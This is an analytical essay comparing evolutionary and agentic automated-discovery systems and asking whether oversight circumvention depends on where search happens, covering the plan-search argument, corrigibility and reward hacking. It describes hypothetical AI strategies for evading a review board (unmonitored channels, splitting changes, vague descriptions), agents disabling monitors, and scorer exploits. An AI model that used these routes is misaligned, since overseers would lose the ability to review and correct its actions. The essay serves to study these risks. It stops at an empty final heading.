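# Outer-loop evolutionary search and agentic inner loops: does circumvention depend on where the search happens?

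## Two designs for automated discovery

Automated discovery systems are programs that look for new algorithms, mathematical constructions or engineering designs by producing many attempts and testing each one. Since 2023, the best-known systems have relied on large language models, the AI models behind chatbots, to write the attempts as code. Automated discovery suits problems where nobody knows the best answer but a computer can measure how good any answer is, such as packing shapes into a box, scheduling jobs in a data centre or making code run in fewer processor cycles.

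A candidate is an attempt that such a system submits for scoring, usually a program. An evaluator is the program that scores it. In circle packing, a common benchmark, the task is to place 26 circles in a unit square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. Here, a candidate is a program that outputs 26 positions and radii. The evaluator runs it, checks that no circle overlaps another or extends outside the square, and returns the sum of the radii. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the general setup in Google DeepMind's system of the same name. The user supplies a function that turns a solution into one or more numbers, where higher is better. Some evaluators finish in seconds, while others train a whole machine-learning model. In both cases, the numbers are a proxy for what the user wanted, and the search has little else to guide it.

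The language model receives a text containing earlier programs and their scores, and proposes a changed program. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgenticEvolve* that older evolutionary methods recombined and mutated code without regard to what it computed. A language model can read the earlier program and make a change for a reason.

The remaining work includes picking which earlier program to build on, testing an idea before submitting it, deciding when to submit, and keeping a record of what failed. In one design, a fixed procedure outside the model, called the outer loop, does this work. In the other, the model does much of it as an agent, which means it runs in a session with tools and chooses its own next step. The steps an agent takes between scored submissions make up its inner loop.

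### One cycle of an evolutionary system

Novikov and colleagues print AlphaEvolve's controlling loop as six lines of code. Applied to circle packing, one pass runs as follows.

1. The loop draws a parent from its database of earlier packing programs, plus a few other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It builds a prompt out of the task description, these programs and their scores.
3. The model replies once, with a list of passages in the parent and the text that should replace them.
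4. The loop makes the replacements and passes the resulting child program to the evaluator, which returns the sum of the radii.
5. The child goes into the database with its score, and the next pass begins.

The model in this loop only proposes changes. It has no tools and no memory beyond what the next prompt contains. In one example from the same paper, the prompt shows an image classifier with an accuracy of 0.862. The model replies with a paragraph of reasoning and several replacements that deepen the network and change how it trains. The evaluator then determines whether the change helped, with no further input from the model.

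The rules for drawing parents are simple and fixed in advance. In OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, the parent comes from the top fifth of programs by score 70% of the time, and otherwise from the remaining four fifths (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026, *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*). Many systems also keep an archive that sorts programs into a grid by features such as complexity and retains the best one in each cell, so that higher-scoring programs do not displace an unusual but promising one. Many divide the population into islands, which evolve separately and occasionally copy their best programs to neighbouring islands.

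This loop, repeated hundreds or thousands of times, produces programs that no single request would have produced. The outer loop does no planning beyond scoring the current child, and it has no model of the task or of why one program scores higher than another.

Even in this design, a candidate can do some searching of its own. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, and when they only wanted a good construction, they had it evolve programs that search for one. Each program had a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction found so far, and was scored on the best one it reached. One slow call to the model could then set off a lightweight computation that tried millions of constructions. The outer loop selects among these search programs, so the search happens on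 two levels, apart from whatever the language model contributes.

### From FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The evolutionary design became widely known through FunSearch, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with a language model. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of at most 10 to 20 lines. It drew millions of samples from small models, and larger models brought no benefit. AlphaEvolve, which followed in May 2025, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language and needs only thousands of samples. Its prompts include much more context, its evaluators can run for hours, and its results improve with stronger models. Its discoveries include a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications; the best method known for that setting since 1969 needed 49.

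Because the number of samples needed to reach a good program fell from millions to thousands, each sample presumably contributes more. Georgiev and colleagues found the same tradeoff on a smaller scale when they ran one problem with two models. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one. So the outer loop and the model can partly substitute for each other, and a label such as "evolutionary" is not enough to determine how much either contributed to a given result.

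The design is still in use. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve on Google's cloud service in December 2025, and it became generally available in July 2026. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* lists the familiar parts: a mixture of models, a program database and a prompt sampler.

### One cycle of a persistent agent

CORAL, a framework for the same kinds of task (Qu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), leaves most of the loop to the model. An agent keeps one working session across many submissions. It can read and write files, run commands and see their output.

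On circle packing, the agent starts from a document that states the task and lists the available commands, with instructions to first read the leaderboard, the best earlier attempts and any notes. It then works in a loop, planning a change, editing the packing program, running it on the spot and looking at the result, for as long as it sees fit. In the runs that Qu and colleagues analysed, the agents tested every circle-packing attempt locally before submitting it, though there were fewer than 30 attempts. They did so less often on other tasks, and never on one where the evaluator generates random tests.

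When the agent is ready, it issues a single command. The framework saves the current files, loads the evaluator from a folder the agent cannot see, runs it in a separate process with a time limit, and returns a score and comments. The agent then writes down what it learned and plans again. It can also resume from any earlier attempt.

The notes give a fair picture of the inner loop. In one note, from a task to reduce the number of processor cycles a program needs, an agent records that moving an operation from a saturated arithmetic unit to one with spare capacity cut the count from 1,187 to 1,181. The agent also explains why the same move one level deeper made things worse, works out the lowest count each unit would allow, and lists what to try next. A stateless proposer might find the same edit, but on its next turn it would have no record of the explanation or the list unless a fixed rule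 put them in the prompt.

CORAL gives the agent some direction. It prompts the agent to reflect after each evaluation, to organise the notes after every ten, and to try something fundamentally different after five evaluations without improvement. Several agents can also work in parallel and read one another's attempts. This resembles migration between islands, except that each agent chooses what to take from the others.

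### Who controls each step

Qu and colleagues break both designs into the same four steps, which makes the transfer of control easy to see.

| Step | Evolutionary system (AlphaEvolve, OpenEvolve) | Persistent agent (CORAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve: gather earlier candidates and results | Fixed rules draw the parents and fill the prompt | The agent reads what it chooses |
| Propose: produce a new candidate | The model, in one request | The agent, over many edits and local tests |
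| Evaluate: obtain a score | The loop sends every valid child to the evaluator | The evaluator is still external, but the agent decides when to call it |
| Update: store what the step taught | Fixed rules add the child to the database or prune it | The framework logs every attempt, and the agent writes its own notes and reusable tools |

In both designs, the evaluator is outside the model, so neither AlphaEvolve's model nor a CORAL agent can award itself a score. Unlike AlphaEvolve's model, a CORAL agent can investigate before it submits and use the result of one experiment to choose the next.

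### The systems in between

Several systems from 2026 do not fit entirely in one column of the table. One way to order them is by who chooses what to build on.

In Vesper, the system of Ishibashi and colleagues, the outer loop still controls the search. It picks each parent by score, as OpenEvolve does, and stores the result, but a coding agent with tools writes each candidate, rather than a model producing it in a single reply. A second agent then reviews the candidate and rejects it if it games the scoring. AgenticEvolve gives the agent more control. One persistent agent runs each island, and it can read any program in the archive and continue from whichever it chooses. The system keeps the archive, the grid and the migration between islands, but it only suggests migrating programs to the agent.

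AVO, which Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AVO*, developed at the chipmaker Nvidia, goes further. The paper states the change as a pair of formulas. Write P for the earlier solutions and their scores, and Vary for whatever produces the next candidate. In systems like AlphaEvolve,

Vary(P) = Generate(Sample(P)),

where Sample is a fixed rule for choosing parents and Generate is the language model. In AVO,

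Vary(P) = Agent(P, K, f),

where K is a library of reference documents and f is the scoring function. The agent chooses its own parents, consults the library, and calls the scoring function as often as it wants while it works. An outer rule survives: a new version enters the official line only if it passes the correctness checks and at least matches the best score so far. A supervising mechanism also steps in when progress stalls. In a seven-day run the agent explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions, so most of the trying and discarding took place inside its session.

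CORAL logs every attempt instead of admitting only improvements. Other systems go further and have no outer controller. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) presents ReASearch, in which a single agent with tools runs the whole search. The agent picks what to test, works out why an attempt failed, chooses the next change, and decides when to check a result or start afresh. Its reasoning showed search behaviour that designers usually program into a controller.

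Although Peng and colleagues also place *SimpleEvol* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) among the systems without an outer controller, it doesn't fit cleanly into either design. It removes the population and parent selection and keeps a single running history, which the model periodically condenses into working notes. But the model still writes each candidate in one call, without tools, and waits for the score. Vesper is nearly the reverse, because each candidate gets a fresh agent session with a full set of tools, and the only things carried over from earlier sessions are in the parent program and a database that the agent can query in some configurations.

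The designs therefore differ in degree, and at least four features can vary separately: memory across candidates, tools for running code before submission, the choice of parents, and access to files. File access does not follow the order given above. Vesper gives the agent the least say over parents, yet the agent can read and change anything in its workspace, which contains the evaluation code as well as the algorithm. CORAL's agents choose far more for themselves but cannot open the evaluator. In AgenticEvolve, the agent's tools reach two files, and the evaluator and its test data are kept elsewhere. But the scripts the agent writes run as ordinary processes on the host machine, so the separation depends on rules and later audits, not on a sandbox enforced by the operating system.

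Zhu and colleagues tried to measure how much hand-built structure surrounds the model with a single number. Their index adds the number of components that choose or route candidates, the number of distinct kinds of model call, and the logarithm of the total number of calls. FunSearch scores 6.9, SimpleEvol scores 6.0, and two more elaborate evolutionary systems score around 9. The index serves its intended purpose of testing whether simpler frameworks make better use of stronger models. It seems less useful for identifying where the search happens, because it has no term for tools or file access, and about half of SimpleEvol's score comes from the number of calls.

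Varying one part at a time is more informative. Peng and colleagues ran AgenticEvolve in a second configuration that removes only the agent's ability to run experiments and keeps the session, archive, migration and evaluation budget the same, so any difference in results comes from the experiments. The word "stateless" can mislead, because a model without tools can still deliberate at length before it answers, and a diagram of the system would not show this. With one of the models they used, OpenEvolve produced between 15,000 and 27,000 tokens of output in a single request (a token is a word or a piece of one), against about 1,000 per request for the agent.

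Peng and colleagues leave open how to divide a search between the agent and the evolutionary machinery, and their concern is program quality. The division may also matter for safety. All these systems work under constraints: an evaluator that is supposed to represent the real goal, files they should not open, and people who may want to stop or correct them. According to a well-known argument in AI safety, a sufficiently powerful search over plans tends to find ways around human oversight. In an evolutionary system, a fixed rule might keep a program that got past a constraint by chance, without any planning. A persistent agent might arrive at the same program by reasoning about the constraint. If such a system gets around a constraint, does it matter which part did the searching?

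## The claim that powerful plan search gets around oversight

The argument that powerful search tends to get around human oversight comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation known for its pessimism about controlling advanced AI. They develop it at length in a September 2021 text-chat debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, a more optimistic AI safety researcher, which Soares moderated. Much of the debate is about what Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, which roughly means finding actions based on the outcomes they lead to. That November, the researcher Rohin Shah condensed the debate into a chain of steps for a newsletter. In the log of their discussion of the summary, Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument", because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have stressed other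 points with someone else. He also wanted the conclusion to hold only "by default", since he does not rule out that somebody finds a way around it.

The part of the argument that concerns oversight has three premises and a conclusion. The numbered version is a reconstruction, because Yudkowsky and Soares make these points in various orders and wordings.

1. Some tasks require a search through a large space of possible plans that ranks them by their expected outcomes.
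2. Many of the high-ranked plans remove obstacles, and human oversight is sometimes one of the obstacles.
3. A constraint that the ranking does not count carries no weight, and blocking one route leaves the next best route open.

So a search powerful enough for these tasks tends toward plans that get around oversight.

Yudkowsky describes plan search using two functions. One, written here as o(p), gives the expected outcome of a plan p, and the other, U, scores that outcome. The search returns the plan with the highest U(o(p)). Soares gives a reason to think that hard tasks need something like this. If a few obvious actions were enough, people could just take them. A plan that reliably reaches a distant goal has to work despite whatever comes up on the way, and its parts must not undo one another. In his example of a plan whose parts do, someone trades five oranges for two apples, and then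 the two apples for four oranges.

Raemon's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with the researcher John Wentworth, gives one possible reason why plans that remove obstacles would rank high. Wentworth imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work. Most plans near the top involve acquiring resources, because resources help with almost anything. Most ways of acquiring resources are also unfriendly to people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to fit them. Soares extends the point to oversight by comparing a good plan to a laser that can refocus in fog and find its way past mirrors. Shutting the system down or giving it a new goal disturbs the plan as fog or a mirror disturbs the beam, yet people want the plan to overcome every disturbance except these two.

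Suppose a system has to find a plan to cut a data centre's energy use, and a review board must approve every change. If the system ranks plans only by the energy they save, the approval requirement has no effect on the ranking.

| Plan | Energy saved |
|---|---|
| Make the changes through a channel the board does not monitor | 30% |
| Split each change into pieces too small to need approval | 28% |
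| Describe the changes so vaguely that the board approves them unread | 26% |
| Submit every change and wait for a decision | 20% |

The unmonitored channel ranks first. If the engineers close it, the search moves on to splitting the changes, and then to vague descriptions. AI safety researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. Banning one plan leads the search to the best plan the ban doesn't cover, which is often similar to the banned one. The plan that complies with the board ranks first only if the engineers anticipate and block every alternative, or if the ranking deducts more than ten points for avoiding review.

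### A strong and a weak reading

The argument deliberately has no premise about where the search runs. Yudkowsky asks his readers to picture a paperclip-maximising AI as a mindless, malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will in fact lead to more paperclips. Whether some of those outputs would kill the programmers is a fact about the world and doesn't depend on how the machine arrives at them. He makes a similar point about a cat, whose brain may contain no explicit search for ways to catch a mouse because evolution and the cat's own past failures have already adjusted the parts to work together to catch one. In Soares's words, "the consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". Soares applies this even to a loop in which people and an AI keep revising a plan together. The argument would therefore cover both an evolutionary loop like AlphaEvolve's and a persistent agent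 like CORAL's, though whether the search's location matters anyway is a separate dispute.

The 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts more weight on what AI systems want. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs its argument in a review from his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, training leaves an AI with a tangle of strange drives. At least one of them is probably open-ended, so that the AI can always do a little better by using more matter and energy. The 2021 version applies more readily to an outer loop, which has no drives, because it requires only a plan and a ranking rather than a system with motivations.

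The scope of the argument also depends on what "powerful" means. On a strong reading, the conclusion applies to any sufficiently powerful search in any domain, while on a weak reading it applies only to search that models the world, including the people who oversee it, and can act in that world through its outputs. Yudkowsky's advice to Ngo, that in some sense "it is the search itself that is dangerous", supports the strong reading, but in the same debate he accepts an exception that fits only the weak one. He thought it plausible that people could build a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover, with an outer framework like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, directing the search. He considered science a much harder case than theorem proving, because its results have to make sense to human judges and the system has to form hypotheses about the real world. On many interpretations,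 the system also has to devise experiments, which means planning for their consequences.

Yudkowsky did not expect such exceptions to help much. A system that learns to drive red cars is very close to one that can drive blue cars, whether or not anyone wanted that, and he expected training on hard problems to produce general abilities in the same way. So he seems to hold something like the weak reading, and to predict that sufficiently capable systems will meet its conditions by default. The strong reading applies to a fixed loop that scores circle packings if the loop searches hard enough, while the weak reading applies only if something inside the loop, such as the language model, represents the evaluator or the people around it and uses that knowledge.

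### Chess and the missing threshold

In a comment under Raemon's post, Ngo replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks: beating a grandmaster at chess, solving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company, and taking over the galaxy. The argument keeps the same structure each time, but it clearly fails for chess. Chess programs search through possible moves and evaluate the consequences, and they play far better than any person, yet their plans threaten nobody. Searching for plans and ranking them by outcome is therefore not enough to make a system dangerous, and the argument is incomplete without an account of which tasks make such search dangerous.

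One reply in the thread was that chess programs are safe because their programmers can describe the whole search space, which contains only moves. Another commenter imagined an oracle without that restriction, which looks for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster. It might advise the player to ask how the grandmaster's trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster would take this as a hint that the player knows about an affair, and deliberately lose. Both systems aim to win the game, but the oracle's plans can exploit the opponent's private life. This suggests that the range of plans available matters at least as much as the strength of the search, which again favours the weak reading.

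A third commenter proposed that danger depends on how hard a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. That seems sensible, but the commenter didn't specify how hard or how entangled. Someone asked why the danger should not begin with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky, and another participant admitted that nobody knows the threshold. Shah and Yudkowsky disagree partly about this. Shah expects the heuristics in AI systems to become gradually less shallow until they produce the kind of plans Yudkowsky worries about, and he thinks Yudkowsky expects a sharper change. Soares does predict a "phase shift", and he says he was surprised by how far shallow pattern-matching had already gone.

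### What the mathematics of late 2026 tests

Mathematics is a better test than chess because the problems are much harder and nobody can list the moves in advance. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234, and solved special cases of another 27%. Ninety of the proofs concern problems on an AI-compiled list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Complete proofs exist for 42% in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the proofs.

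OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put this at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result, which they take to rule out the swarms of 10,000 agents behind some earlier work. They count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results and describe most of the others as general proofs. A fixed outer loop needs partial scores to improve on. A near miss in a search for a counterexample can often get one, as a mediocre circle packing does, but a general proof usually scores nothing until it is complete. Most of the searching therefore probably happened in the model's own reasoning, though it is hard to be sure because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results.

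Ngo had guessed that the argument would fail for the Riemann hypothesis as well as for chess. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the proof. An AI did not run this search alone, so OpenAI's release is the cleaner test in that respect.

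These results count against the strong reading. The searches were powerful enough to settle questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and their useful output was a set of proofs. A defender of the strong reading can reply that the searches were still not powerful enough, but without a threshold fixed in advance, they could say that whatever the results had been. The results are consistent with the weak reading, because a correct proof works without anyone being persuaded, outmanoeuvred or kept from interfering.

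The test gives a less clear result for the first premise, that some tasks require a search through ranked plans, because a finished proof does not show whether the model tried thousands of approaches or recognised a familiar pattern early on. Yudkowsky allowed for something like the second possibility in 2021. He thought that a fairly shallow system with a very wide memory and a very deep search might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory, without ever understanding mathematics as abstractly as people do. The results are good evidence that AI can do very hard intellectual work in a closed domain, but weaker evidence about what that work requires.

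These proofs provide almost no evidence about the second premise, which concerns removing obstacles. The space of proofs contains no overseers, and the people who check a proof want the same result that the search is designed to find. A system that performs a closed task is also not necessarily limited to that task. Claude is a general model that also writes code and runs as an agent, and OpenAI calls its own system a frontier model that it is working to release. Ngo hoped for systems that would be much better at science than at taking over the world. A proof from a general model shows that the model is good at mathematics, but it is little evidence of how good the model is at other things.

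Even this domain has one connection to the outside, the checker. Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof. *黎曼猜想迎来大结局！Lean官方认证：Claude证明无误* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 新智元, describes how the Lean community answered them.

- Is it the right theorem? Alpöge had proved the statement that already stood in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had examined it many times.
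- Does all of the code compile? Dozens of people reported that it did, although each run took about 100 gigabytes of memory.
- Has anyone altered a definition or slipped in an extra axiom? Members of the community restated the hypothesis in a separate file and used two independent tools to compare it with what Alpöge had proved.
- Is Lean itself sound? Its official kernel, the core program that accepts or rejects proofs, had once had a flaw, which the developers fixed four hours after its discovery. Several independently written kernels therefore also checked a 61.6-gigabyte export of the proof.

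The last two checks matter most for the argument. If a search ranks proofs only by whether Lean accepts them, an invalid proof that relies on a hidden axiom or a flawed kernel scores as high as a valid one. The community made the evaluator robust by adding independent checks. This was possible because mathematics has an exact standard of correctness, which few other fields have.

### Plans that a system only states

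Ngo objected to the second premise on the grounds that a system need not act on its plans. It could write them down and let people decide what to do. Yudkowsky asked how the system would select the plans that people see. If it selects them for what would happen once people follow them, the plans still act on the world, with people as one of the steps. He saw no obvious gain in safety from having a person retype the system's DNA sequences into an email to a laboratory instead of having the system send them itself. He called a planning system that is not consequentialist about its plans "nonwet water".

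Ngo then proposed a planner that solves problems in hypothetical situations and has no goals in its actual situation. Yudkowsky conceded that such a planner, if people could build it, would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. He said someone could describe the real world to it as its next hypothetical, and it would then produce plans for the real world with no change to its internals. Soares pointed out that describing a plan still differs from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that the difference is a single line of code in the outer shell.

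Ngo also asked whether training could tilt a system so that it spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out the plan. Yudkowsky replied that 1% is lethal for a system that can design nanotechnology. He said the share would have to be so small that the system never finishes the thought that some step would kill its operators.

Shah thinks that having a system only state its plans does not solve the problem but raises the level of intelligence at which it leads to disaster, because the plan has to be complicated enough that the people executing it don't notice where it leads. Raemon and Wentworth doubt that reading the plans helps that much. People may be unable to tell friendly plans from unfriendly ones, and if good plans are rare, they will have to read many to find one.

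The Riemann proof runs to about 17 million lines of code, and nobody could establish that it is correct by reading them. People can rely on it because programs checked every step against an exact standard. No such program exists for a plan to run a company or reorganise a laboratory, so someone has to read the plan or trust its source. Shah's point looks strongest for plans that a competent person can follow in full, and much weaker for plans as long and intricate as that proof.

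Carlsmith raises a different doubt about the second premise. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares tend to assume an AI so dominant that it can get past people with very little effort or risk, so even a slight benefit makes doing so worthwhile. In practice, an attempt to get around oversight may fail, and failure may leave the AI worse off. In the energy example, suppose the board discovers the unmonitored channel half the time and then reverses all the changes. The expected saving drops from 30% to 15%, which is less than the 20% available from asking. Carlsmith calls measures of this sort option control, meaning limits on what a system can do rather than on what it is motivated to do. He relies on it mostly for systems of intermediate ability. It should help less against a system that can predict when the board will look.

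### Constraints that carry weight

The third premise is about constraints that the ranking does not count. Some constraints cannot simply be added, because they do not fit into a ranking of outcomes. Corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown without working against it, may be one. *Simplifying Corrigibility* calls a property "anti-natural" if a ranking of end states cannot straightforwardly capture it. Under the conditions that MIRI set out in 2015, an agent should shut down on request, not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, not create new agents that resist correction, and otherwise pursue some goal. *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues that, of these, only the ban on preventing shutdown is anti-natural. The worry about successor agents, for example, is mainly about drastic and irreversible effects, which a ranking can penalise. One commenter doubted that manipulation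 fits into a ranking so easily, and asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in a hundred years whether an AI had manipulated him in 2032.

Steven Byrnes's *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* (2021), written in response to the debate, argues that an agent can care about what happens along the way as well as about end states. A mixture of the two might make it both capable and willing to accept correction. Ngo had suggested something similar when he proposed obedience as a goal that training might instil about as firmly as the human survival instinct. Yudkowsky doubted that rules could replace goals, because reality is so complicated that a rulebook covering all of it would be unmanageably long, which is why people find a goal-directed mind so useful.

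Carlsmith develops the idea in most detail. An agent with a rule against lying rejects any action that involves a lie, even if refusing to lie now means it will tell five lies later. He wants AI systems to follow instructions in this way, including instructions to accept shutdown. A system could still pursue a long-term goal when asked, but it would do so because following the instruction requires it. Yudkowsky has often argued that agents without a consistent ranking of outcomes end up wasting resources, as in Soares's trade of oranges and apples. Carlsmith replies that this waste may be small next to everything else that makes an agent effective, and so may put little pressure on a system to drop its rules.

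In the energy example, a rule against avoiding review would exclude all three shortcuts, whereas a list of banned actions excludes only the actions on it. Carlsmith does not think such a rule solves the nearest unblocked strategy problem. He accepts that even a system with ideal human morals might find a route to power that those morals permit, if it has enough routes available. The rule also needs the right weight. A penalty of five points for avoiding review would still leave the unmonitored channel ahead, by 25 to 20. An absolute ban might make the system so cautious about breaking the rule that it is of little use, and Carlsmith's best guess is that absolute bans are a mistake.

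Shah takes another approach, in which agents accept correction because of how their goal is defined. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are. A request to stop is then evidence that it has misjudged them, which gives it a reason to comply by its own standard. Shah compares this to a parent who stops doing something because the child cries, despite knowing far more than the child about most things. The correction changes the estimated value of each plan in the ranking, so the agent takes it into account without a separate rule. The usual objection is that the agent will stop deferring once it has learned all it can about what the person wants, because a request to stop then gives it no new information. If its designers also described the goal wrongly, it has no reason to let them fix the description.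 Shah's answer is that people can go on knowing things about their own preferences that even a much smarter system does not. That seems plausible for small matters, but it is less reassuring when the system's goal is wrong and the system does not regard it as wrong, which is when people most want correction to work.

Much therefore depends on whether a system applies a constraint correctly in situations its designers did not foresee. Carlsmith compares two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that matched honesty throughout training. The second AI may still behave well in every situation that matters, just as image classifiers recognise most new pictures of cats even though they do not see cats as people do. He thinks rejecting forbidden actions tolerates small errors because it is more like classifying cats than like producing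 the most cat-like image possible.

The comparison with image classifiers also counts somewhat against Carlsmith. Researchers can fool these classifiers by searching for pictures that exploit their errors, and a search over plans can get past a constraint in the same way if it keeps generating alternatives until one passes. A constraint that is reliable on ordinary new cases may fail on the cases that such a search selects. Carlsmith grants that systems that might destroy the world need to be far more reliable than image classifiers. He proposes to study the question experimentally by training a system on one set of options and testing which options it rejects in another.

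## Three kinds of circumvention and what each requires

People usually call it reward hacking when an AI system gets around its constraints, but the term covers very different things. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests new models, uses it both for exploiting bugs in scoring code and for subverting the setup of a task. Neither necessarily involves the people who oversee the system, but the argument about plan search is about those people. This section therefore uses three narrower terms to distinguish the cases.

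| Term | Meaning | Example in circle packing | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer exploit | A candidate scores high because of an error in the evaluator and does not do the intended task | Some circles overlap, and the evaluator misses it | An error that candidates can reach |
| Boundary violation | An attempt to read, change or reach something the system was not given | The agent tries to open the folder that holds the evaluator | Access to something outside the task |
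| Resisting correction | Acting to reduce people's ability to notice, stop or change what the system does | The agent disables the alert that tells an engineer to check the run | A representation of the overseers and a way to affect them |

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* makes a similar distinction for tests at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. "Grader gaming" means exploiting a gap in the automated scoring, and "solution contamination" means finding information that gives away the answer. These categories don't exactly match the ones used here. The paper counts disabling the checks inside a test as grader gaming, while here an agent that edits checks it should have left alone commits a boundary violation. The paper also has no category for resisting correction.

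*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) separates flawed objectives from weaknesses in the environment, but it partly sorts cases by how the researchers repaired them. Some game-playing agents learned to leave the area where they had control, so that the game's built-in AI fought for them. The researchers changed the boundary, so this counts as a weakness in the environment. If they had added a penalty instead, it would have counted as a flawed objective. The agents' behaviour was the same in either case, so the repair is a poor guide to what that behaviour required.

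### Errors, access and overseers

An evaluator's error makes an exploit possible only if it leads the evaluator to accept something it should reject. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the verifiers of a software benchmark. Of these, 24 wrongly rejected good work and only two wrongly accepted bad work.

The search also has to produce candidates that trigger the error. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) trained a language model on simple arithmetic tasks with errors planted in the grader. When the word "python" made the grader accept wrong answers, the share of problems the model solved on its first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much it gained by doing so. The model did not learn to exploit an error that occurred only half the time. An evolutionary loop may be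 able to exploit rarer triggers and less reliable errors, because it keeps individual high scorers instead of adjusting a model toward what works on average. One lucky candidate can stay in the database if the loop never scores it again.

A boundary violation depends more on permissions than on intelligence. AlphaEvolve's model has no tools, but it writes candidate programs, and a program that runs outside a sandbox can open files. METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on one set of tasks as on another. This may be because the model could read the whole scoring function in the first set, but those tasks may also have been harder.

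Resisting correction requires the most. OpenAI suggests that future models could circumvent oversight as they become more situationally aware, meaning that they know more about their own circumstances. Misleading an overseer does not by itself count as resisting correction. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a simulated claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of a ball instead of grabbing it. This was a scorer exploit, because the observer was in effect the evaluator and the claw's controller almost certainly had no representation of a person.

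*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) offers a test of whether an agent intends an outcome or only causes it. The agent intends the outcome if a different action would be at least as good for the agent were that action guaranteed to produce the same outcome. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing a job, but there is a 50% chance that a monitor alerts an engineer, who stops the job and leaves the agent with nothing. The agent can disable the monitor but loses one point for doing so, so it expects 9 points if it disables the monitor and 5 if it leaves it alone. If the monitor were certain to be off anyway, leaving it alone would earn 10 points, so by this test the agent intends the monitor to be off.

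Now suppose no engineer would intervene, and the agent closes every background program, including the monitor, because the freed memory raises its expected score from 5 to 9. If the monitor were guaranteed to be off, that would not free the memory, so the expected score from leaving the programs open would still be 5. The agent disables the monitor in this case too, but as a side effect. In Ward and colleagues' own example, a robot that fetches coffee intentionally resists being switched off, because it has to stay on to get the coffee.

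### Benefiting from an error without representing it

The outer loop, the candidate and the language model are the three parts of an evolutionary system that could conceivably represent an evaluator's error. The loop stores a score with each program but cannot distinguish an earned score from a mistaken one, and the candidate only executes. The model could recognise the error, but circumvention can occur without that. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), for instance, some programs omitted the final step that cuts the output down to a selection, apparently by mistake, and so returned every item. Evolution kept them because the evaluator never checked the output's length.

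Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for trained models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model can consistently take actions that earn high reward without any internal concept of reward. They call it reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. METR gives the example of an AI that played a boat-racing game and could not have known that it was cheating, because it never learned what the objects in the game stood for or how the game was meant to be played.

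*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) proposes a less demanding standard, based on Duff's legal definition, under which someone intends a result if they want it, believe that an act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. An agent trained by trial and error might meet this standard even without a model of the world, though the paper acknowledges that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. It probably does for questions about oversight, because such an agent can pick up habits that happen to keep it running but cannot work out a new way past an engineer it has no representation of.

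### Tests for what a system represents

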